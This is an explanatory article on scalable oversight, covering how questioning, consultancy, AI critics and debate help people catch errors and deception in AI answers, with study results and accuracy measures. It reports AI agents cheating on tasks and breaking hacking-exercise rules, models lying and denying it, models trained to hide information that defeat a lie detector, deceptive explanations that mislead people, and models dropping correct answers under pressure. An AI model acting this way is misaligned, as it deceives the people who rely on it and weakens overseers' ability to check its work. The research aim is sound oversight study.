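# Questioning, critique and debate as ways for people to detect errors and deception in AI outputs

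## What are these protocols and how is their success measured?

Questioning, critique and debate are procedures that help a person decide whether an AI's answer is right. They are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. Developers train AI models partly on human ratings of their answers, so a rater who mistakes a plausible wrong answer for a correct one passes the mistake on to the model. Anyone who acts on an AI's advice can make the same mistake.

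Suppose a town official with no training in chemistry asks an AI whether a new water treatment will corrode the town's old lead pipes. The AI confidently says it won't and supplies two pages of calculations that the official can't follow. A wrong answer would look much the same to them. The official could ignore the AI and guess, question it about its calculations, ask a second AI to look for mistakes in them, or have two AIs debate the answer. Researchers call the person who must decide the judge, and in many experiments a weaker AI takes this role. A protocol is a fixed set of rules that sets who speaks and in what order, what the judge sees, and how the judge reaches a verdict.

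### Error and deception

An AI can give the same wrong answer through honest error or deception. For example, it might say that a set of pipes will not corrode because it applied a formula outside the range where it holds. Or it might have worked out that the pipes will corrode and said the opposite, perhaps because reassuring answers earned approval in training. Asking the AI to redo the calculation may be enough to reveal an honest error, but a deceptive AI would answer smoothly and leave out the evidence against its claim. A judge who looks only for evasive behaviour, however, will miss honest errors. Since the judge seldom knows whether a wrong answer would be a mistake or a deception, a protocol has to work for both.

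Current models still cheat on some tasks. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, listed how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) cheated on ordinary work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%.

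In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tested tried to break the explicit rules of hacking exercises some of the time. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called the action permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. Cheating therefore does not prove an intent to deceive. Even with a record of a model's actions, investigators can struggle to tell error from deceit, and asking the model is a weak check.

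### The protocols

| Protocol | Who speaks | What the judge sees | Who chooses the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question answering | Nobody; the judge answers alone | The question, often with two possible answers | There is no side to choose |
| Consultancy | One AI, with questions from the judge | The AI's case for one answer and its replies | The experimenter, who usually assigns the wrong answer half the time |
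| Open consultancy | One AI, with questions from the judge | The AI's case for one answer and its replies | The AI |
| Answer plus critic | One AI answers and a second AI, the critic, looks for flaws | The answer and the critique | The first AI picks its answer; in some versions the critic may endorse it |
| Debate | Two AIs, usually over several rounds | Both cases and the replies to each other | The experimenter, who gives the AIs opposite answers |

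Direct question answering is the baseline because it shows what the judge can do without help, but its form varies between studies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) gave AI judges a question and two answers to pick from, so guessing would score 50%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used AI judges, but had the model solve programming problems and puzzles from scratch, where guessing would score close to zero. Direct-answering scores from the two studies are therefore hard to compare.

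In consultancy, the judge may ask the AI probing questions over several rounds. This becomes cross-examination when the follow-up questions aim to expose contradictions or claims the AI cannot support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has much the same structure as consultancy, since one model argues for an answer and a less capable person decides whether to accept it. Open consultancy is the closer match, because nobody tells an ordinary chatbot which answer to defend.

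*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) introduced the term and described a version with a training step that later experiments mostly leave out. The AI picks a side and argues for it, and its reward is the judge's belief in that side. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, an AI that seeks the reward will settle on the truth, even if it would otherwise mislead the judge. But if a false answer can be made just as convincing, the AI can defend it every time, whereas the judge would still be right half the time if sides were assigned at random. For their open version, Kenton and colleagues reused the existing consultancy runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, without any training.

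These two forms of consultancy correspond roughly to two kinds of wrong answer, deception and honest error. A consultant that must defend an answer it would otherwise reject imitates a deceiver, while a wrong answer in open consultancy is usually the AI's own mistake. The imitation is imperfect. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had already trained the models used as consultants to be honest, which may have made them bad at deceiving.

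A second AI acting as a critic gives the judge a specific objection to check. In the pipes example, the critic might point to the line where the calculation assumes the wrong acidity. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the first AI's solution, so it never had to invent an objection to a correct one. In debate, the second AI must argue for the opposite answer, and both AIs try to win the judge's verdict. The theory is that each will then expose the other's false claims.

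### How experiments create a judge who knows less

An experiment on oversight needs questions that the judge cannot answer but someone else can, because otherwise nobody could score the verdicts. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching, in which the AI's ability lies between that of a group of non-experts and that of a group of experts. The non-experts use the AI under some protocol, and the experts then score the result. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with people who questioned a chatbot. The rationale, as Michael (2024) explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, experts might use the same protocol to supervise an AI that is better than they are. That last step is an extrapolation that sandwiching cannot test.

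Most studies drop the expert group and use questions with known answers, which is cheaper but limits the research to settled matters. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that results from such questions may not carry over to subjects where the answer is not clear-cut or needs nuance.

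The judge's disadvantage can come from a hidden text. In the experiments that Michael describes, the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the judge sees only their arguments and any verified quotations they choose to show. This creates an information gap, meaning that the AI can see material the judge cannot, and such a gap is easy to produce and repeat. But the judge would have understood the story after reading it, while the town official has all the calculations and still cannot follow them. A protocol may also help in such a test merely because it gives the judge useful quotations, a possibility that Elasky and colleagues raise about the earlier debate studies.

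The official faces a capability gap, a difference in skill or knowledge that remains when both sides see the same material. Researchers can reproduce it by recruiting people who lack the relevant expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules), and collected 507 decisions from human judges.

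A weaker AI can also act as the judge. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues used, the stronger model solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles on its own and the judge model solved 12.5%. AI judges make very large studies practical, such as the one by Kenton and colleagues, which used about five million model calls. These studies give only indirect evidence about human judges, since a weak model and an untrained person may not be misled by the same arguments.

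### Measures of success

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, compared with a baseline. When a text is hidden from the judge, direct question answering without the text gives a floor, and the same task with the text gives something close to a ceiling. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a score well above the floor and as high as the ceiling. Comparing debate with consultancy is a weaker test. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this comparison largely shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half of the time.

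Another approach is to record the judge's answer before the protocol starts and measure the change. Carro and colleagues asked each participant to choose between two statements, showed them a debate or a consultancy, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% under debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% under consultancy, a drop well within chance. Comparing only the final scores puts debate about nine points ahead, while comparing the changes puts it about nineteen points ahead. The larger figure is also an imperfect measure, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more wrong answers to correct.

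Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, but some do more harm than others. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts as right, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. For the official, a false positive means lead in the water, while rejecting a correct answer might mean paying for an unnecessary survey. Training has a similar imbalance. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false positive teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward the model had earned. Repeated false positives also encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting mistakes in the grading instead of doing the task.

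Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence in each of fifty verdicts will be right in about forty of them. An organisation could then act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones elsewhere. The evidence on human judges is mixed. Michael reports better calibration under debate than under consultancy, and Carro and colleagues found that highly confident verdicts after a debate were the more reliable ones. But in the human experiment behind *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who gave the top confidence ratings of 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. Of these 107 judges, 86 had judged a debate containing a deliberate manipulation, so high confidence may be a poor guide when a debater exploits the judge's biases.

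Macro-F1 deals with judges who lean towards one verdict. It starts from two quantities, here for the verdict "wrong". Precision is the share of the answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and recall is the share of all the wrong answers that the judge marked wrong. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for the verdict "right" gives a second F1 score, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the AI, and judges who usually agree score high on accuracy when most of the answers are right.

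### Why the AI's own error rate matters

A judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50% if the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong side half the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own side and is right nine times in ten, the same judge scores 90%. Sudhir and colleagues call this arrangement OpenTrust. They point out that it would beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong and mostly truthful AI, although it involves no oversight.

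Compare a second, invented judge who does check, and who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

| Judge | AI is right on | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts | 50 of 100 | 50% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Checks | 50 of 100 | 75% | 40% | 0.74 |
| Always trusts | 90 of 100 | 90% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Checks | 90 of 100 | 87% | 40% | 0.70 |

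The checking judge is equally skilled in both settings, but it is 25 points more accurate than blind trust in one and three points less accurate in the other. Checking improves accuracy only if the judge catches more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. This judge catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the AI is right with probability *p*, checking therefore helps when 0.6 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 0.1 × *p*, which holds until the AI is right about 86% of the time. The measured value of a protocol thus depends on how often the AI is wrong. Published experiments fall on both sides of the 86% threshold. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, open consultants chose the right answer on between 71% and 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The invented judge would gain about ten points over blind trust at 71% and lose nearly two at 88%.

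Researchers disagree about which setting to use. In a reply to Roger's post, a researcher who had run consultancy experiments defended the even split because the judge gains nothing by deferring, so any accuracy above 50% reflects information that the protocol supplied, and small effects are easier to see. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines a problem that an even split hides: people who supervise a capable AI will expect it to be right, and that expectation may stop them from noticing errors. The study gave 192 people difficult questions and a model that was right on 75% of them, told participants that the model was correct most of the time, and tested whether they could do better than the model alone. This test is more realistic for the official with the water pipes, but the even split is better for finding out whether a protocol conveys anything to the judge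 at all.

Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on the AI's record. Their agent score difference compares how strongly the judge believes an AI that argues for the true answer with how strongly the same judge believes an AI that argues for the false one:

agent score difference = log(belief in the true answer when an AI defends it) − log(belief in the false answer when an AI defends it)

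With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. A judge who always trusts the AI believes both fully and scores zero, no matter how truthful the AI is. The measure requires an AI that can argue for a falsehood when instructed to about as well as a deceptive AI would by its own choice, and nobody can yet confirm that current models can.

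## Can a person expose a wrong answer by questioning one AI?

Questioning needs the fewest resources of any protocol, because it takes only the AI that gave the answer and a judge with time for follow-up questions. Like cross-examination in court, it relies on a false story being harder to keep consistent than a true one. The judge has an advantage over a lawyer, because the judge can repeat a question in a new conversation, where the AI can't see its earlier answers. But an AI may drop a correct answer as soon as someone doubts it, and it can give fluent reasons for a wrong one.

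### Questioning techniques

A judge can start by asking for the AI's reasons. This breaks a conclusion the judge cannot assess into smaller claims, one or two of which may be checkable. The town official might learn that the calculations about the lead pipes assume a certain acidity, and ask the waterworks for the measured figure. However, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plausible explanation can hide a bias or a shortcut, so a wrong answer can come with reasons that look orderly.

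The judge can also reword the question and ask it again, preferably in a new conversation. An AI that guessed the first time may give a different answer, but one that has learned a falsehood will tend to repeat it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, and it got 81 wrong. Tran then told it to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. The model repeated 67 of the wrong answers exactly and changed the other 14, but still got them wrong. New conversations also produced no right answers. A judge who took a repeated answer as a sign of truth would have accepted most of these errors.

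Another approach is to ask about other things that would have to be true if the AI's answer were correct. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that named Ben Affleck as the director of a film. The follow-up question was whether he is known for directing any films. Such questions help a judge who knows nothing about the claim itself but knows something about its consequences. A false claim passes this check if its consequences happen to be true, or if the AI's other answers contain errors consistent with it.

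The judge can check an AI's answers against each other by splitting a question into parts and asking about each part separately. For a multiple-choice question, the judge can ask whether each option is true, starting a new conversation each time. If the AI endorses two incompatible options, at least one is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. If the AI endorses the same wrong option every time and rejects the rest, the judge won't find a contradiction.

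Asking for a source can give the judge evidence beyond the AI's own statements. This works only if the judge opens the source and reads the relevant passage, because an AI can invent a reference or misread a real one. The judge also has to understand the passage, which a layperson may be unable to do.

### A short cross-examination

One of the models that Cohen and colleagues tested claimed that an octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, has eight corners, when it actually has six. When the examiner asked how many corners an octahedron has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each one, which describes a cube.

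If an AI falsely claims that an octahedron has eight corners with three edges at each, a questioner who knows little geometry would not expose the error by asking for the number of edges. Three edges at each of eight corners make 24 edge ends, or 12 edges, and an octahedron does have 12 edges. The false claim would pass this check, and the correct edge count would seem to support it.

A better question is how to build an octahedron from simpler shapes, because the answer gives the person something to count. Suppose the AI replies, correctly, that you join two square-based pyramids at their bases. The person counts four corners around the shared square and one at each tip, which makes six. This conflicts with the AI's earlier answer, and the person can sketch the shape to see which answer is wrong. If the AI had described a cube again, its answers would have been consistent, and the person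 would have needed a picture of an octahedron from another source.

### People questioning an unreliable chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave people a chatbot that was often wrong and let them question it however they liked. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test set that ranges from high-school to professional level. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, and had five minutes for each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. They did not have time to read the whole story, but the chatbot had the full text.

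| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

People who questioned the model beat their unaided scores by 18 and 28 points, and the model's best scores by about ten. Conversations about the exam questions averaged eleven turns and two restarts. Participants learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it for facts and definitions before showing it the whole question, so that a false answer would not influence them. Participants working on stories asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

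The study had only five people per task. The researchers left out the best performer in each group because those two hardly needed the model, scoring 84% and 89% alone. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which could teach them which tactics worked, although their accuracy rose by less than one point on average between the first and second half. The chatbot was not trying to mislead anyone. Consultancy experiments, in which the AI may have to defend a wrong answer, are a harder test of the human judge.

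Access to the model also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, from slightly below their accuracy to slightly above it. The researchers also combined the participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. This vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims because it stated them confidently and the participants did not know enough to object.

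### Letting another model ask the questions

Cohen and colleagues automated the procedure. One model, the examiner, receives a claim and writes questions for the model that made it. After reading the replies, the examiner can write follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it declares the claim correct or incorrect. In one examination, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When questioned directly about who the god of marriage is, the other model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

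When ChatGPT was both the examiner and the model being examined, a majority vote over three examinations caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, depending on the set of questions. Of the claims the examiner rejected, 82% to 87% were false. When ChatGPT was asked only whether it was sure, 18% to 36% of the false claims were caught. In tests with GPT-3, the share of false claims caught fell by six or seven percentage points when the examiner asked no follow-up questions.

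These results come from AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. Each examiner also questioned either a copy of itself or a much smaller model, so none was weaker than the model it questioned. The method also had trouble with consistent falsehoods. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had given more wrong answers during the questioning. They suspect that the model had learned a set of false facts that agreed with each other.

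Villa and colleagues worked on improving the questions. Their program turns a model's explanation into short statements, looks for links between them, and writes yes-or-no questions along with the answers a consistent model would give. In one example, a Jewish guest donates items to a charity auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. A model that had to choose which guest was giving picked the Sikh guest. The program then asked whether donating items is giving. To be consistent with its choice, the model would have to answer no.

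Human raters gave 45% of the program's attempts full marks, meaning the question could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. Another 30% produced no usable question. A language model working without the program got full marks on 38%, but more than half of its attempts produced flawed questions, which are harder to filter out than missing ones. The raters judged only the questions, so the experiment does not measure how many wrong answers the method would expose.

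Longer conversations can also expose errors. *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, a 2026 paper on spotting made-up answers, reports that models often waver or reverse themselves when a conversation starts from such an answer. In one example, the model named the wrong musical, briefly mentioned the right one and then went back to its mistake, so a judge who relied on its final answer would still have been wrong.

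### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Direct questions are a poor way to tell whether a model is lying. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of follow-ups and never admitted lying when asked whether it had just lied. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions.

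The researchers instead asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying in general, some were about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some were nonsense. They asked each one separately, directly after the suspected lie. A simple statistical classifier then used the yes and no answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied. The classifier was trained on examples of GPT-3.5 lying and telling the truth on instruction, and it needed no knowledge of the subject of the suspected lie.

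The researchers scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored above 0.99 on lies about new topics. In role-plays where a lie would help the model but nobody had told it to lie, such as selling a dog breed with health problems, the classifier scored 0.76. Its score fell to 0.42 when the model had adopted a user's wrong suggestion, though using the probabilities behind each yes-or-no answer raised that to 0.74. The classifier does not detect honest errors. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, it still rated them as unlikely to be lies.

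Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retested the method at AISI and trained a new classifier for each model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Across 31 models instructed to lie about trivia, the method tended to work better on the more capable ones. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One type assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender. The method's median score on these 13 models was 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.85 on the same base models when they were instructed to lie.

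The method also did little better than chance on models that were merely instructed to keep the gender secret, so training was not the only reason for the drop. How well the method works may depend on the kind of lie. Asking a model directly whether it had lied, and reading its internal activity as it answered, scored 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A person using a chatbot through an ordinary website cannot see its internal activity and often cannot see its full reasoning.

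### When a challenge costs a right answer

Judges who suspect an error will often just say so, which can make the model's answers less accurate. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises an early experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Tran's model did worse after an objection that gave no reason. It abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones, which cut its accuracy from about 60% to 30%.

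Lee (2026) found in *Room to Reconsider* that such challenges can help if the model has room to think. Lee told models that their answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens (about 70 words), it corrected 12% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy barely changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones. Tran's experiment used short answers, which may partly explain the different result. As with a judge who checks answers, the overall effect depends on how often the AI was right to begin with. Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy. Corrections added about 14.7 percentage points and abandoned answers removed about 9.0, for a net gain of about 5.7. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose about eight points. But the rates also vary with the questions.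 On an easier test, where Qwen3-4B started at 86%, it abandoned only 4% of its right answers, and its accuracy again rose after the challenge.

Lee tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that every model it tested, including the larger Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, lost accuracy when the user proposed a wrong answer. DeepSeek and Qwen were especially vulnerable when the suggestion came with a justification written by another model.

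The judge's wording can also change the model's answer. When Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, added the user's supposed answer to an objection, the final answers of three small models matched that answer 14 to 49 percentage points more often. A model that agrees when a judge asks "isn't it really B?" may therefore only be repeating the judge's suggestion.

A reversal also does not show that the AI has found a flaw in its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that strong reasoning models under pressure most often failed by continuing to reason correctly and then stating a wrong answer. In Lee's tests, one model opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. A judge is safer asking which step was wrong and checking that step than treating a concession as a correction.

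In Tran's experiments, giving a model new evidence worked better than expressing doubt about its answer. Across four models, a single retrieved sentence fixed 90 of 111 persistent errors when it contained the answer, but only 20 of 330 when it did not. Sentences without the answer also did harm, in the worst case making a model abandon 70% of its correct answers. A judge who already has a sentence containing the answer may not need the AI, so this result is more relevant to correcting an AI's errors than to discovering them.

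### When explanations make a wrong answer convincing

Many people do not ask the question that would expose an error. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 participants read AI responses, some of which contained an error, and could reply with requests. When participants later said they had noticed the error, they had named it in a request 72% of the time. When they had only suspected it, they had named it 1% of the time and agreed with the faulty paragraph 90% of the time. Participants also wrote fewer requests when the AI had first asked them clarifying questions.

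*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right one. People who knew more about chatbots did better.

A judge who asks for reasons may be persuaded by them even when they are false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people whose first rating was near the truth had further to move when the explanation was false.

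People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not measurably better protected against deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew the topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading one. People were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, would not have supported the conclusion. This gives some support to asking whether the reasons lead to the answer. But the participants could not ask questions and only read short, fixed texts by GPT-3, which is much weaker than today's models.

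Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared ChatGPT's explanations with evidence that people could read for themselves. Eighty people judged whether claims were true, using claims written to be hard to check. One group had no help. The others saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim. The single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

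| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, passages and single explanations helped about equally, with accuracies of 73% and 74%, but people who read explanations needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, however, they did worse than people with no help. Some said the explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Showing the passages next to the explanation did not clearly solve the problem.

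When people did recognize that an explanation was wrong, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said a claim about where a man had died and been buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. A judge can look for contradictions without knowing the subject, but a more careful model would contradict itself less often.

Having ChatGPT argue both sides reduced blind trust. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that the single explanation got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it got right. Since the second group was much larger, overall accuracy with the two-sided version was roughly 69%, a little below accuracy with the passages alone. In several cases ChatGPT could not argue the side it had been given and agreed with the other one, which showed people which side was weaker. People would lose that clue if a model could argue equally well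 for a false claim.

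## Does a second AI that looks for flaws help?

When an AI explains its own answer, it mostly gives reasons to believe it, whereas a critic gives the judge reasons to doubt it. The judge reads the answer and the critique before giving a verdict. The critic can be a different model or a second copy of the one that answered.

A critic is useful if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. The official would have to examine every line of the lead-pipe calculations to find a wrong acidity, but once a critic points it out, the official only has to compare it with the waterworks' figure. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built their research on this difference in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, but they warn that it doesn't always exist. For example, a critique of a plan to stop climate change may raise economic questions that are as hard to settle as the original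 question.

### Critiques the judge can check

Some critiques give readers an easy way to check them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to review code written by ChatGPT. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that files in a similarly named folder would also pass. A person with no security training can confirm this, because "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

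CriticGPT also reviewed an encryption program and warned that one of the program's software libraries could clash with an outdated, insecure one. A judge who doesn't know the libraries has to take this warning on trust, but McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT invented at least one of its comments on that program. If the judge can't tell which comments are invented, they are just trusting the second AI instead of the first.

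Experts also value objections they can test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI criticisms of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist called an objection among the most damaging because it exposed an inconsistency within the paper and required no outside knowledge. In another case, an AI reviewer found that numbers in a paper were in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible heart rate.

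### Early tests on summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the model criticised a summary for placing a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game.

The researchers then asked paid workers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, some honestly and some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Half of the workers saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Six people worked on each question, each under a different condition, and none of them had seen the passage before.

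Workers with the critic listed about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. They found fault with 78% of the AI-written summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, while workers without help found fault with 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6. These figures alone don't show that the critic helped, because the workers might have adopted bad critiques. The researchers therefore asked the people who had planted the flaws to assess what the workers had written about the misleading summaries.

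| Misleading summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Workers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of invalid criticisms hardly changed, but their number rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary as the total grew. Even with the critic, workers missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the number of minor flaws they found increased the most. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The task was also fairly easy, since a worker could finish it in about ten minutes. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can make people more thorough, but it provides little evidence about whether one helps judges who lack the knowledge to check an answer.

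### Noticing a flaw without stating it

A critic can only help if it puts the problem into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model recognised poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong. They had trained it both to write critiques and to say whether an answer contained any flaw, so they could compare the two.

One test compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement. The second used the model's critiques, with a person deciding whether each stated flaw was real and how serious it was. If the first method picks better answers, the model's judgement contains information that its critiques leave out.

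The yes-or-no judgements picked better summaries than the critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. They also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test. Flaws that the model noticed but didn't state may not explain the whole gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of a worker whose summaries often had flaws, and mark a summary down without finding anything wrong in it.

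McAleese and colleagues later found many cases of the reverse, in which critics caught bugs that a model trained to detect them had missed. They trained separate models to detect planted bugs in programs. On the tenth of programs where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A judge therefore shouldn't assume an output is sound because a critic reports no flaw, since the critic may have missed the flaw or failed to express it.

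### CriticGPT

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that people rated highly. This differs from training a critic to win the judge's verdict, which rewards persuasion.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. An earlier reviewer had already noticed these bugs, and they were usually easier to find than the planted ones. On these, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. They preferred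 critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone 60% of the time.

Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many serious problems as CriticGPT alone, and more than reviewers working alone. They also reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though still more than reviewers without it. Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering its output.

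CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without a critique, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is loose, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had singled out. About three-quarters of CriticGPT's reports did not lead to a serious downgrade.

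Most of these tests measured how many flaws people reported, not whether they reached the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts by asking reviewers to choose between a correct and a faulty solution to a hard programming problem. The reviewers had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them choose correctly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find one that worked, but only one critique of each, and they suspect the critic needed more computation to spot such subtle bugs.

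### Invented flaws and the value of checking

A critic that reports more problems usually catches more real ones but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by making CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which setting would help human raters most. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about invented bugs.

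How much a critic helps depends on how the judge responds to its flags, as an invented example shows. An AI gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The critic flags 16 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. The table compares a judge who ignores the flags, one who rejects every flagged answer, and one who checks each flagged answer and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
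|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Obeys every flag | 84 | 4 | 12 |
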